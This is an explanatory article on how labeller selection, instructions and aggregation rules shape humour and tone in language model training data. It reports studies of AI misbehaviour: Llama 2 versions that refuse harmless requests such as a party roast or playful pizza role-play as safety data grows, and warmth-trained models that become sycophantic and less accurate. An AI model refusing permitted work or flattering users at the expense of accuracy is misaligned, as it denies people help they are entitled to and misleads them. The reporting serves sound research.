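# Choosing labellers and standards for humour, tone and other subjective qualities in language model training data

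## How do judgements of humour and tone become training data?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of existing writing, after which it can write in almost any style but has no consistent style of its own. A second phase, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Many of a model's habits come from this phase, such as how long its answers are and whether it attempts jokes. Some of the post-training data comes from labellers, who write, rate or compare answers. Humour, warmth and tone are subjective qualities, meaning that two informed people can disagree about them without either being wrong. A developer who wants a funny model therefore has to decide whose judgements of humour to collect, and then convert those judgements into numbers.

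### From a toast to a score

Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a model to respond well to requests such as "write a toast for my brother's wedding". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

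First, a labeller reads a prompt, such as a request for a wedding toast, guesses what the user wants and writes a good answer. OpenAI collected answers to about 13,000 prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means it trained the finished model a little further on this small, chosen set. At this stage, the model learns the labellers' taste directly from their writing. If the labellers like to open toasts with an embarrassing story about the groom, the model will tend to do so too.

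Next the fine-tuned model writes several toasts, and a labeller ranks them. OpenAI showed labellers between four and nine answers at once, because one ranking yields many comparisons (six pairs from four answers, thirty-six from nine). Each pair, marked with the answer the labeller preferred, is an item of preference data. The developers use these items to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts this network until the preferred toast in each pair tends to get the higher number.

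The last step doesn't require anyone to read the toasts. The language model answers about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the model moves far from its fine-tuned version, because the model could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

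*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reach the same goal without a separate reward model. The developer trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred toast more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The method relies on the same theory of how people choose, so it raises the same questions about labellers.

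The mix of human work has changed since 2022. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026, early post-training depended heavily on carefully written human answers, but much of the human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks near the limit of what models can do. Developers of the newest models have not made public how they divide the work of comparing answers between people and AI judges (language models that stand in for the labeller).

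### Why labellers compare answers

Human comparisons were used to train simulated robots before they were used to train chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a good scoring rule. People can recognise a backflip, however, and the robot learned it from about an hour of people choosing between clips one or two seconds long. In some of the paper's tasks, people also found it easier to compare two clips than to score either one.

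Many people who could not write a funny toast can tell which of two is funnier. Lambert considers this gap between judging and producing a core reason preference data works so well. In *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, Lambert adds that developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

To check a factual answer, such as when the Eiffel Tower opened, a labeller can look up the date, and a second labeller who gives a different date is wrong. A program can check sums, or whether a response follows an instruction such as "answer in lowercase". Neither method works for the toast. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *HelpSteer3-Preference* about stories, whose pace and creativity resist verification, to explain why human judgements are still worth paying for. The user knows the brother and is best placed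 to judge the toast, but a labeller judges it instead. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeller working only from the prompt may mistake what its writer intended. A labeller who has never met the groom must largely guess whether a joke about him works.

A weakness of comparison is that it is relative, so the better of two toasts may still be dreadful. Some interfaces include a button for "about the same", while others use a scale with an even number of points, so that the labeller has to lean one way. Developers often then reduce the scale to a winner and a loser before training, which records a slight preference and a strong one in the same way.

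### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of toasts A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a labeller will pick A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and to 95% if A leads by three. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Adding ten to every toast's score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

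Training uses the formula to fit the reward model's scores to the labellers' choices. For each pair, the software computes the probability that the current scores gave to the labeller's actual choice, then takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred toast one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Many small adjustments to the model, over tens of thousands of pairs, reduce the total loss.

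The formula assumes that a single number captures everything that matters about an answer, that preferences never run in a circle, and that it makes no difference which labeller made the choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that real preferences often violate them. All three are doubtful for toasts. A labeller might prefer toast A to B for its jokes, B to C for its warmth, and C to A because C is shorter, and no three numbers can reproduce that pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such circles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons.

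For humour, the more serious assumption is that all labellers share one score for each answer. Suppose seven labellers in ten prefer the toast with the stag-night story. The formula then scores that toast 0.85 higher than the other. It would give the same lead if all ten mildly preferred the story and each picked it seven times in ten. But in the first case, the other three labellers may have found the toast offensive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal hidden groups of this kind; labellers would have to rank three or more answers.

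In principle, a reward model trained on every individual label, not just the majority's choice, should give the preferred toast a smaller lead when labellers disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried training both ways in *Diverging Preferences*. In both cases, the reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when labellers had disagreed as when they had agreed, so a minority's taste can disappear from the score altogether.

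### Four decisions

Every project that collects such data has to decide who the labellers will be, what to tell them, how to check their work and how to combine their judgements. These decisions differed widely between InstructGPT and HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker Nvidia.

| Decision | InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference, from Wang and colleagues |
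|---|---|---|
| Who labels | About 40 contractors who did well on a screening test | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions; specialist subjects require a degree, work experience or fluency |
| What to tell them | Detailed written instructions for each task, and a chat room for questions | Written guidelines, a six-step scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, and a request for a brief reason with every choice |
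| How to check | Onboarding, agreement rates, and a comparison with a second group who took no screening test | Three to five independent labels for each pair; removal of labellers who perform badly |
| How to combine | All comparisons train one reward model | Average the three labels closest to one another; discard the pair if those three span more than two points |

Instructions can change which answer a labeller prefers, even when the labeller's taste stays the same. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they did the final evaluation. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could prefer one of two answers when producing training data and the other in the final evaluation.

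The rule for combining labels can remove or hide disagreement about humour. Wang and colleagues discard widely split pairs because they take the split to mean that the task was too subjective or that labellers missed something important. This is sensible for coding questions, but for toasts it removes many of the pairs on which senses of humour differ, and some of the pairs that remain look unanimous when they were not. Suppose five labellers rate a pair of toasts −3, −2, +2, +2 and +3, where a minus sign favours the first toast. The three closest labels, +2, +2 and +3, average 2.3, which rounds to 2. The pair therefore enters the dataset as a clear win for the second toast, with no record of the two labellers who clearly preferred the first.

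Neither project asked labellers about humour by name. *HelpSteer* (2023) lists humour, quality and creativity among the attributes labelled in Open Assistant, an earlier dataset from volunteers. When labellers give only an overall verdict, a joke matters only as far as it changes that verdict, and the developer cannot tell afterwards whether they preferred a toast because it was funnier or because it was shorter.

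### Measuring agreement

The most common check on labels is inter-annotator agreement, or how often labellers give the same judgement. The raw percentage overstates agreement, since two people tossing coins would match half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance. Two labellers who agree on 72% of pairs, where chance gives 50%, have a kappa of (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues called quite high for such a complex task.

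The agreement expected by chance depends on how often labellers use each label. If two labellers each call 90% of texts jokes and the rest non-jokes, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.44. Researchers also use related measures, such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which handle more than two labellers, and weighted versions of Cohen's kappa, which penalise large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. Figures from different studies are therefore seldom exactly comparable.

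Agreement scores also depend on whether they were measured before or after the labels were filtered. In the raw labels of *HelpSteer2* (2024), a predecessor of the Nvidia dataset in the table, the weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team kept only the three closest labels for each item and removed labellers who were untrusted or often disagreed with the others. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890, also after filtering. Some of that agreement reflects good recruitment, but removing labels that disagree is bound to raise agreement among the rest.

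Labellers agree more on whether a text is humorous than on how funny it is. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) had labellers mark whether each tweet was humorous and, if so, how funny. Among the eleven who labelled most, alpha was 0.63 for the first question and 0.26 for the second. Agreement is somewhat higher when labellers compare two jokes instead of rating each one, at least when the jokes are far apart in funniness. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five expert labellers picked the funnier of two captions for a cartoon. Any two of them agreed 77% of the time when the captions ranked 10th and 1,000th, and 68% of the time when they ranked 30th and 300th. Corrected for chance agreement of 50%, those figures are roughly 0.55 and 0.35.

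### What low agreement can mean

A developer cannot tell from a low figure alone what went wrong, or whether anything did. Carelessness is one possibility. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, cites a finding that labellers were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate held for toasts, two labellers with identical tastes would still agree only about 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5, which makes 72.6% look respectable.

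People also contradict themselves for reasons other than inattention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which respondents gave answers without holding any opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. A labeller who has no preference between two toasts must still choose one. The effect on a dataset can be large. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

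Vague instructions cause another kind of disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller and emotionally supportive to another. "Better toast" is at least as vague. One labeller may look for the toast that would get the most laughs, and another for the one least likely to upset the bride's parents. Rewriting the question fixes this disagreement. Showing each labeller the same pair again a month later would not reveal it, because each applies their own standard consistently.

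Differences in taste also cause disagreements between labellers. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in two preference datasets by hand according to cause, allowing several causes for each. Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% of the cases in one dataset and 22% in the other, length in 38% and 44%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. One pair that divided labellers consisted of two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", a choice that can't be settled by checking facts. The sorting also required judgement, and the three researchers who did it reached kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58 with one another.

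*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a more direct test of whether disagreement comes from carelessness or taste. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. Any two of them agreed 53.9% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected by chance, with an alpha of 0.070. Yet they typically spent minutes on each pair, and on three pairs all seven voted the same way. For six of the seven, the overall choice also tracked at least one specific quality, such as engagement or empathy, far more closely than random clicking would allow. This is weaker evidence of care than it looks, since a hasty reader who picked a favourite and ticked it all the way down the form would leave the same pattern. The unanimous votes are stronger evidence, and suggest that the students could recognise a clear difference in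 quality when there was one, and that most of the pairs were close enough for personal taste to decide. An agreement figure therefore depends on the pairs as well as the people, and a developer can raise it just by choosing stories or toasts that differ more in quality.

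## Whose judgement is a labeller supposed to give?

Suppose a customer complains to a shop's AI assistant that a parcel has gone to the wrong address for the third time. The assistant drafts a reply with a new delivery date and adds, "Your parcel has now seen more of the country than most of our staff." The company developing the assistant asks a labeller whether this joke is too sarcastic for a customer-service reply. The labeller might find it funny, expect most customers to hate it, and suspect that the company would approve it. The labeller could base the answer on any of these judgements, and developers seldom say which one they want.

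Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should first settle whose judgement labellers are supposed to give, because the answer affects whom they recruit and everything they do afterwards. Coyne distinguishes three roles that labellers can play: extension, evidence and authority.

### Three roles for a labeller

Labellers in the extension role try to judge each joke as the designers would, because the designers don't have time to judge every joke. A designer who later disagrees with a labeller can overrule them, since the aim is to copy the designers' preferences.

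Labellers in the evidence role tell the designers something they did not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether jokes like this one make customers more likely to complain again, or a community's opinion, such as whether most customers would find the joke rude. A designer who likes the joke can still reject a labeller's answer, but needs some reason to think the labeller is wrong.

Labellers in the authority role decide the matter. If they rule the joke out, that gives the designers a reason to remove it, even if the designers still believe it is harmless, much as the losing side in a vote has a reason to accept the result. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone crowdworker has this authority. A group could acquire it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to follow its decisions.

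One objection is that labellers can hardly have authority over a company that pays them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and sometimes give them power to supervise the government itself. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a statute usually protects an agency's independence, while a panel of labellers has only the company's promise.

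### What each role requires

The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the parcel joke. Evidence has two rows because facts and community views need different procedures. Gold labels are answers that the designers fixed in advance.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who usually agree with the designers | "Does this joke fit our tone policy?" | Compare them with gold labels and with other labellers' answers | Majority verdict |
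| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, such as experienced support staff | "From your experience, would this joke make the customer more likely to complain again?" | Compare labellers with one another | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample of customers, or people who know customers' views well | "Do you find this joke too sarcastic?" or "Would most customers?" | Avoid gold labels and agreement scores | Keep the percentage who gave each answer |
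| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the assistant make jokes like this?" | Avoid gold labels and agreement scores | A rule chosen for its fairness, with majority vote as the starting point |

The table gives two ways to learn what customers think, and there is evidence against relying on people who claim to know. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked American Democrats, Republicans and Independents whether YouTube comments offended them, and whether the same comments would offend the other groups. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other most when guessing what would offend Republicans, yet both guessed badly. A company that asks its young office staff what elderly customers find rude could likewise get consistent answers that are wrong. People may misjudge their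 political opponents more than they misjudge customers, but asking the customers avoids the risk.

Small changes in the question can also change the answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed people comments from online forums and pictures of clothes, meals and dogs. Some participants said only whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a school meal, and the researchers then applied a rule that banned those features. Other participants read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The first procedure produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. People seem more lenient when they know they are enforcing a rule.

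A company that asks labellers "Is this reply sarcastic?" and then rejects every reply they mark as sarcastic will therefore probably lose some jokes that the same labellers would have passed if asked "Does this break our tone policy?" The loss may be modest, since the gap for written comments was one of the smaller ones.

Checking labellers' work is hardest in the last two rows of the table. If customers disagree about the joke, that may be what the company needed to learn, so a low agreement score doesn't show that they were careless. Scoring them against gold labels would be worse, because it would penalise customers for disagreeing with the designers. A company can still catch careless labellers by asking each person the same question twice and comparing the two answers.

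The role also determines what a split verdict means. Suppose 40 labellers in 100 call the joke too sarcastic. If they are standing in for designers who share one view, the 40 have probably misread that view, and the company can go with the majority. A majority verdict also makes sense for factual questions, by Condorcet's jury theorem. If each labeller is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. The improvement disappears if they all make the same mistakes.

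If the labellers are a sample of customers, the finding is that the joke annoys 40% of them. A shop might well drop such a joke, but it can't make that choice if its dataset records only "acceptable". Recording the percentage may not be enough either, since the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained largely failed to reflect such splits. If the labellers are instead a panel with authority to decide, a majority vote would approve the joke. Coyne regards majority vote as only a starting point, because a minority that loses on every question may have a fair claim to extra weight.

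### An older distinction

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, divided labelling into two kinds. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies one written standard, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, everyone gives a personal opinion and the dataset records the range. Neither is better in general, but the researchers complained that many datasets fell between the two, with too little guidance for labellers to apply one standard consistently and too few labellers to survey opinion.

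The researchers ran an experiment to show the difference. Sixty crowdworkers in the UK, in three groups of twenty, labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers chose tweets that had divided earlier labellers. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition.

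Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. Detailed guidelines therefore greatly increased agreement, while a short definition did not increase it. The first and third groups tended to disagree about the same tweets, which suggests that labellers without detailed guidelines rely on their own opinions. A shop that wants labellers to apply its tone policy would need to spell out what counts as too sarcastic, with examples. That may be harder than it was for hate speech, which has recognisable elements such as abuse aimed at a protected group. A kappa of 0.78 shows only that labellers followed the guidelines, which could be bad.

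Prescriptive labelling largely matches Coyne's extension role. In both, someone else sets the standard, and a labeller who departs from it has either made a mistake or found a gap in the instructions. Descriptive labelling matches the role in which labellers provide evidence about community views.

The other half of Coyne's scheme has no clear counterpart. Support staff who predict complaints use their own judgement, as in descriptive labelling, but their question has a right answer, so agreement among them is a good sign. Authority differs from a survey because the company is bound by the result. The same representative panel could split 60–40 on the same question in both cases, but the company could ignore the result only if it was a survey.

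*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the older distinction to language model training and also asks who picks the qualities to label. It classes Anthropic's 2022 preference data as descriptive because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne classes the same project as evidence. Kirk and colleagues do not recommend an approach to developers, but they warn that open-ended instructions can look democratic while a few American crowdworkers make the choices. Coyne recommends different approaches for different qualities.

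### When roles conflict

Coyne considers it "flatly inconsistent" for a developer to want labellers who both share its taste and speak for the public. Suppose the developer recruits 500 people who match the public in age, sex and region, tests them on fifty jokes that its designers have already judged, and dismisses everyone who disagrees too often. The people who remain may still match the public in age, but no longer in sense of humour. Their verdicts mostly repeat the designers' own, so they don't represent the public's judgement. Coaching the panel with worked examples, or overruling it when it disagrees with the designers, has the same effect.

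The company could instead rule out insults itself and let an unscreened panel choose among the remaining jokes. Each question would then have one decision-maker, and Coyne accepts that a panel's authority can have limits.

Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because they have different aims. They are compatible when the designers themselves want to follow someone else's view. For example, if the designers simply want jokes that customers like, a survey of customers serves both purposes. Evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

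Coyne calls it self-defeat when one part of a project undermines another, as the shop's screening test did. One of Coyne's real examples is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which screened labellers for agreement with its researchers and also asked them how well they could spot speech that was sensitive for different groups. This criticism seems too harsh, because the researchers may have wanted labellers who notice what offends other people, in which case Coyne's own exception would cover them.

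Vague instructions produce a mixture of standards that Coyne calls fragmentation. As with "better toast", each labeller picks a standard, whether company policy, customers' likely reactions or personal taste, and the average of their labels doesn't measure any of these. People in Röttger's third group, who had little guidance, seemed to give their own opinions rather than choose different standards. If that is typical, a developer who gives vague instructions ends up with a survey of the opinions of the labellers it happened to hire.

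In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how labellers use the freedom that such instructions leave them. They took the part of Anthropic's 2022 data in which labellers had chosen the more harmless of two answers, and had GPT-4o compare the answers under 21 principles from a later project on writing chatbot rules with the public. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, the human labellers had still preferred the other answer 28.9% of the time.

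The labellers had never seen the principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them, so this isn't an error rate. But it does mean a developer can't assume that such data follows a reasonable list of principles just because the labellers were asked about harm.

Misattribution happens when a developer publicly describes labellers as having one role but uses them in another. The shop would do this if it dismissed everyone who disagreed with its designers, then announced that the public had chosen its assistant's sense of humour. Coyne finds this especially troubling because the public then appears to share responsibility for harm, even though the company kept control.

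### Should designers set the tone?

Coyne recommends that developers collect separate labels for each quality instead of looking for one procedure that suits them all. People with relevant knowledge should judge factual accuracy, and community views should determine what is offensive. A representative panel should decide whether a model takes sides in political controversies. For style, such as whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral, labellers should follow the designers' judgement, perhaps combined with evidence about what customers like.

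The argument for treating style differently starts from the claim that no tone is objectively correct. The company owns the assistant, its reputation depends on how the assistant talks, and it may have a free-speech interest in that choice. Coyne concludes that other people "lack standing" to demand a say. Leaving style to the designers also makes clear whom to blame when a joke goes wrong.

Sarcasm shows that style is hard to separate from other qualities. Coyne says elsewhere that community views should settle whether a tone is culturally appropriate, and a joke at the expense of a customer with a lost parcel is a matter of cultural appropriateness as well as style. The shop can decide whether its assistant jokes at all, but by Coyne's account it should ask customers which jokes they find insulting.

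A deeper weakness of the argument from property rights is that it works only if the choice of tone doesn't affect other people's important interests. A landlord may paint a hallway any colour, but may not use lead paint. Developers have tended to treat tone as harmless, like the choice of colour, but there is now evidence that it isn't. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that models they had trained to sound warmer made more factual and medical errors. If a friendlier tone makes wrong medical advice more likely, users have a strong claim to a say in it.

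The best reply is that the company can govern accuracy separately from tone. Designers would choose the tone and experts would check the facts, so the company would not need to consult the public about matters of style. This fits Coyne's proposal for separate labels, and it has some experimental support. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on ChatGPT conversations, once with the original answers and once with warmer rewrites. Accuracy often fell even with the original answers. With either version, one model, Llama, dropped from 74% to 65% on a test of common misconceptions. When the researchers instead used warm answers to questions that resembled the tests, Llama stayed at 74%. Some of the damage therefore came from unsuitable training examples, which a developer can replace without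 changing the tone.

After warm training on the better-matched examples, all three models still did worse on a test of whether they stick to what they otherwise treat as true when a prompt pressures them to say something else. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%. All three did better when the tone varied to suit the task than when it was always warm. Even so, the models trained on the matched examples sided with the user in at least nine out of ten questions on a test of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers must tackle sycophancy directly, because adjusting the tone won't remove it. They studied warmth in small models, so larger models, or models trained to be sarcastic, may behave differently.

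The reply therefore succeeds only if the company tests accuracy after training the tone, and is willing to change the tone when accuracy suffers. Someone must also decide how much accuracy to give up for a pleasant manner. Coyne does not say how developers should weigh one quality against another, but suggests asking which of the three roles suits that question too. Extension is a poor fit, because users are the ones harmed by wrong answers. The shop may decide for itself whether to joke about the parcel, but owning the assistant does not give it the right to accept more mistakes about refunds in exchange for better jokes.

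## How are labellers recruited, tested and instructed?

Most applicants for labelling work are strangers to the developer who come through an agency or a freelancing website. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described how they chose among applicants in papers from 2022 and 2023, which are still among the fullest accounts available. None of the tests they described was about humour. The tests could still affect how funny or blunt a model became, because labellers who passed a test of grammar or tact also brought their own sense of humour to the work.

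### Screening for agreement

OpenAI gave applicants for the InstructGPT project two exercises that its researchers had already done: marking which texts were sensitive, and ranking several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who agreed with the researchers about 75% of the time on each exercise, but they treated this as a soft cut-off and made the final choice by judgement.

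Agreeing with the researchers 75% of the time was a demanding standard for ranking. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. An applicant who reached 75% therefore agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, unless the test used clearer cases than ordinary labelling does.

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes four tests for people who wanted to produce training data for Meta's model of that name. One test had 31 questions that asked applicants to grade and rank answers. Members of Meta's team had already answered the same questions, and applicants had to agree with them on at least 27 to pass.

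A pass mark that high leaves little room for applicants whose taste differs from the team's. If the questions are independent and equally hard, an applicant who agrees with the team on nine such questions in ten passes about 81% of the time. One who agrees on three in four, which would have satisfied OpenAI, passes about 8% of the time. The strictness does no harm where one answer is plainly wrong, but some questions might offer two accurate out-of-office messages, one cheerful and one deadpan. If the team preferred the cheerful ones, an applicant would fail by choosing the deadpan message five times. Meta did not say how many of its questions depended on style.

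OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers from the same agencies without testing them, which provides a little evidence on what this kind of screening achieves. The untested labellers agreed with one another more often than those who had passed the test (77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6%). The two groups also gave similar verdicts on which models were better, which suggests that the test had not selected people with unusual preferences. But the comparison was an easy one, with labellers preferring the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and people with very different senses of humour could agree on it.

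Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted those four groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's 69.6% of the time. The drop may be small because most people want much the same from an assistant, or because the labellers, who had all passed the same test, resembled one another.

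### Screening for good writing

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic chose labellers by reading their conversations with the model, which was easier than checking each of their choices. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers.

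The researchers began by recruiting on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers chatted with a model about anything they liked, and at every turn they picked one of the model's two replies to continue with. About 20 prolific workers soon accounted for some 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, looked for sophistication and variety, and invited the best workers to continue. They added freelancers from another site, Upwork, and ended up with a core group of around 30. They banned a few people for very poor work, but dropped nobody for disagreeing with them.

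Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the workers' and found that they matched about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. They called this agreement poor but still trained a successful assistant on the data.

They had also considered the usual checks and found them poorly suited to the task. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two replies becomes harder as the conversation becomes more sophisticated. The model also changed too often for any fixed set of correct choices to stay useful. With humour, a worker who asked for limericks would probably get lower agreement scores than one who asked for capital cities, but would be more useful to a developer who wanted a funny model.

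Anthropic's method probably allowed more varied tastes than OpenAI's or Meta's, because labellers didn't have to share the researchers' preferences. The researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but the crowd was small. All the Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States, because spot-checks had found worse data from workers elsewhere, though nobody studied this systematically. Of the 28 core workers who answered a survey, none was 55 or older, compared with 18 of 115 in the wider pool. A crowd's errors cancel out best when people judge independently, but the core workers discussed difficult cases with the researchers in a shared Slack channel.

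Payment also affected the mix. Freelancers on Upwork earned an hourly rate, and Anthropic found that this made it easier to encourage very good conversations. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed sum per task, which gave them a reason to hurry and put jokes that need a second reading at a disadvantage. They supplied 80–85% of the core group's comparisons in a typical week.

OpenAI and Meta tested writing too, but their staff graded it against each company's own standard. OpenAI scored applicants' answers to delicate prompts out of seven and looked for a six. Meta began with a timed exam of about 50 minutes, in which applicants needed 90% in grammar before they could attempt the parts on reading comprehension and writing style. In the last test, they answered at least six prompts of their choice from a list of 18, and Meta's staff judged whether the answers were good enough for production.

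These writing tests may matter more for tone than the ranking tests, because a model directly imitates labellers' written answers during fine-tuning. The tests favour people who can write clean, standard prose. Some of these people are also very funny, but they may leave out jokes because they infer from a grammar exam that the employer expects standard prose.

### Screening for caution

OpenAI and Meta both wanted labellers who would notice offensive material. OpenAI defined sensitive material as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including sexual, violent, judgemental and political content. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics and cultures they felt able to judge, hoping to build a team that covered many of them. Meta gave applicants 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics, some ranking tasks and two short writing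 exercises, and required them to agree with its criteria on 80% of the answers.

This made sense, because a chatbot that repeats slurs is a bigger problem than one that tells dull jokes. But a lot of comedy is judgemental, political or about sex, and applicants lose marks if they don't flag a rude joke that the researchers flagged. The people who pass are therefore likely to be somewhat more easily worried by jokes than those who fail. Neither company measured whether this happened.

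Meta's paper shows how accumulating cautious examples can affect a model's humour. The company told labellers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. It then trained versions of Llama 2 with different amounts of its safety data, from none to all of it, and gave them the same prompts.

One prompt asked for "hilariously spicy roasts", the affectionate insults comedians deliver at a party for the victim. When trained without safety data, the model called the victim stupid and lazy. With a tenth of the safety data, it compared the victim's wrinkles to those of a Shar-Pei and added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With a quarter, it refused, then offered a milder joke about a person so cheap that they use coupons for the free office coffee. With all the safety data, it wrote no jokes and recommended humour that was "clever, witty, and self-deprecating".

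In another prompt, the model had to play a woman with fierce opinions about pizza and answer an invitation to go out for a slice. Every version trained on half the safety data or less played along. The version trained on all the safety data replied that it would be inappropriate to discuss pizza in a professional setting.

Meta picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it was. The cause was the amount of safety data, not the choice of labellers. The broader figures suggest that the damage was confined to requests that sounded risky. As Meta added safety data, wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27% on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack". On ordinary prompts they never exceeded 0.05%. Scores from Meta's reward model for helpfulness also fell. The roast scored 0.65 with 1% of the safety data and 0.38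 with all of it, and the last pizza answer scored 0.04. A developer who watches such scores can correct the balance. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their training data, reports that Meta ran experiments on the right mixture for its next model, Llama 3.

### What the instructions ask for

Labellers who pass the tests work from written instructions. OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT's final evaluations. It told labellers that a helpful answer uses clear language and does not ramble or repeat the question, and that answers should show kindness and respect towards other people. In borderline cases, labellers were to imagine which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

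That comparison implicitly sets much of the standard for tone. People generally want a customer assistant to be quick and courteous, and few would choose one for being funny. A labeller torn between two wedding toasts, one safe and one riskier but funnier, will tend to favour the safe one if they are thinking of a customer assistant.

Anthropic's instructions deal with tone more directly. Bai and colleagues asked workers to judge whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. They told workers that the right manner depended on the situation. A person describing a painful problem might need empathy, while someone with a practical question would want a short answer without "unnecessary chatter". The instructions said the assistant should always be polite and friendly.

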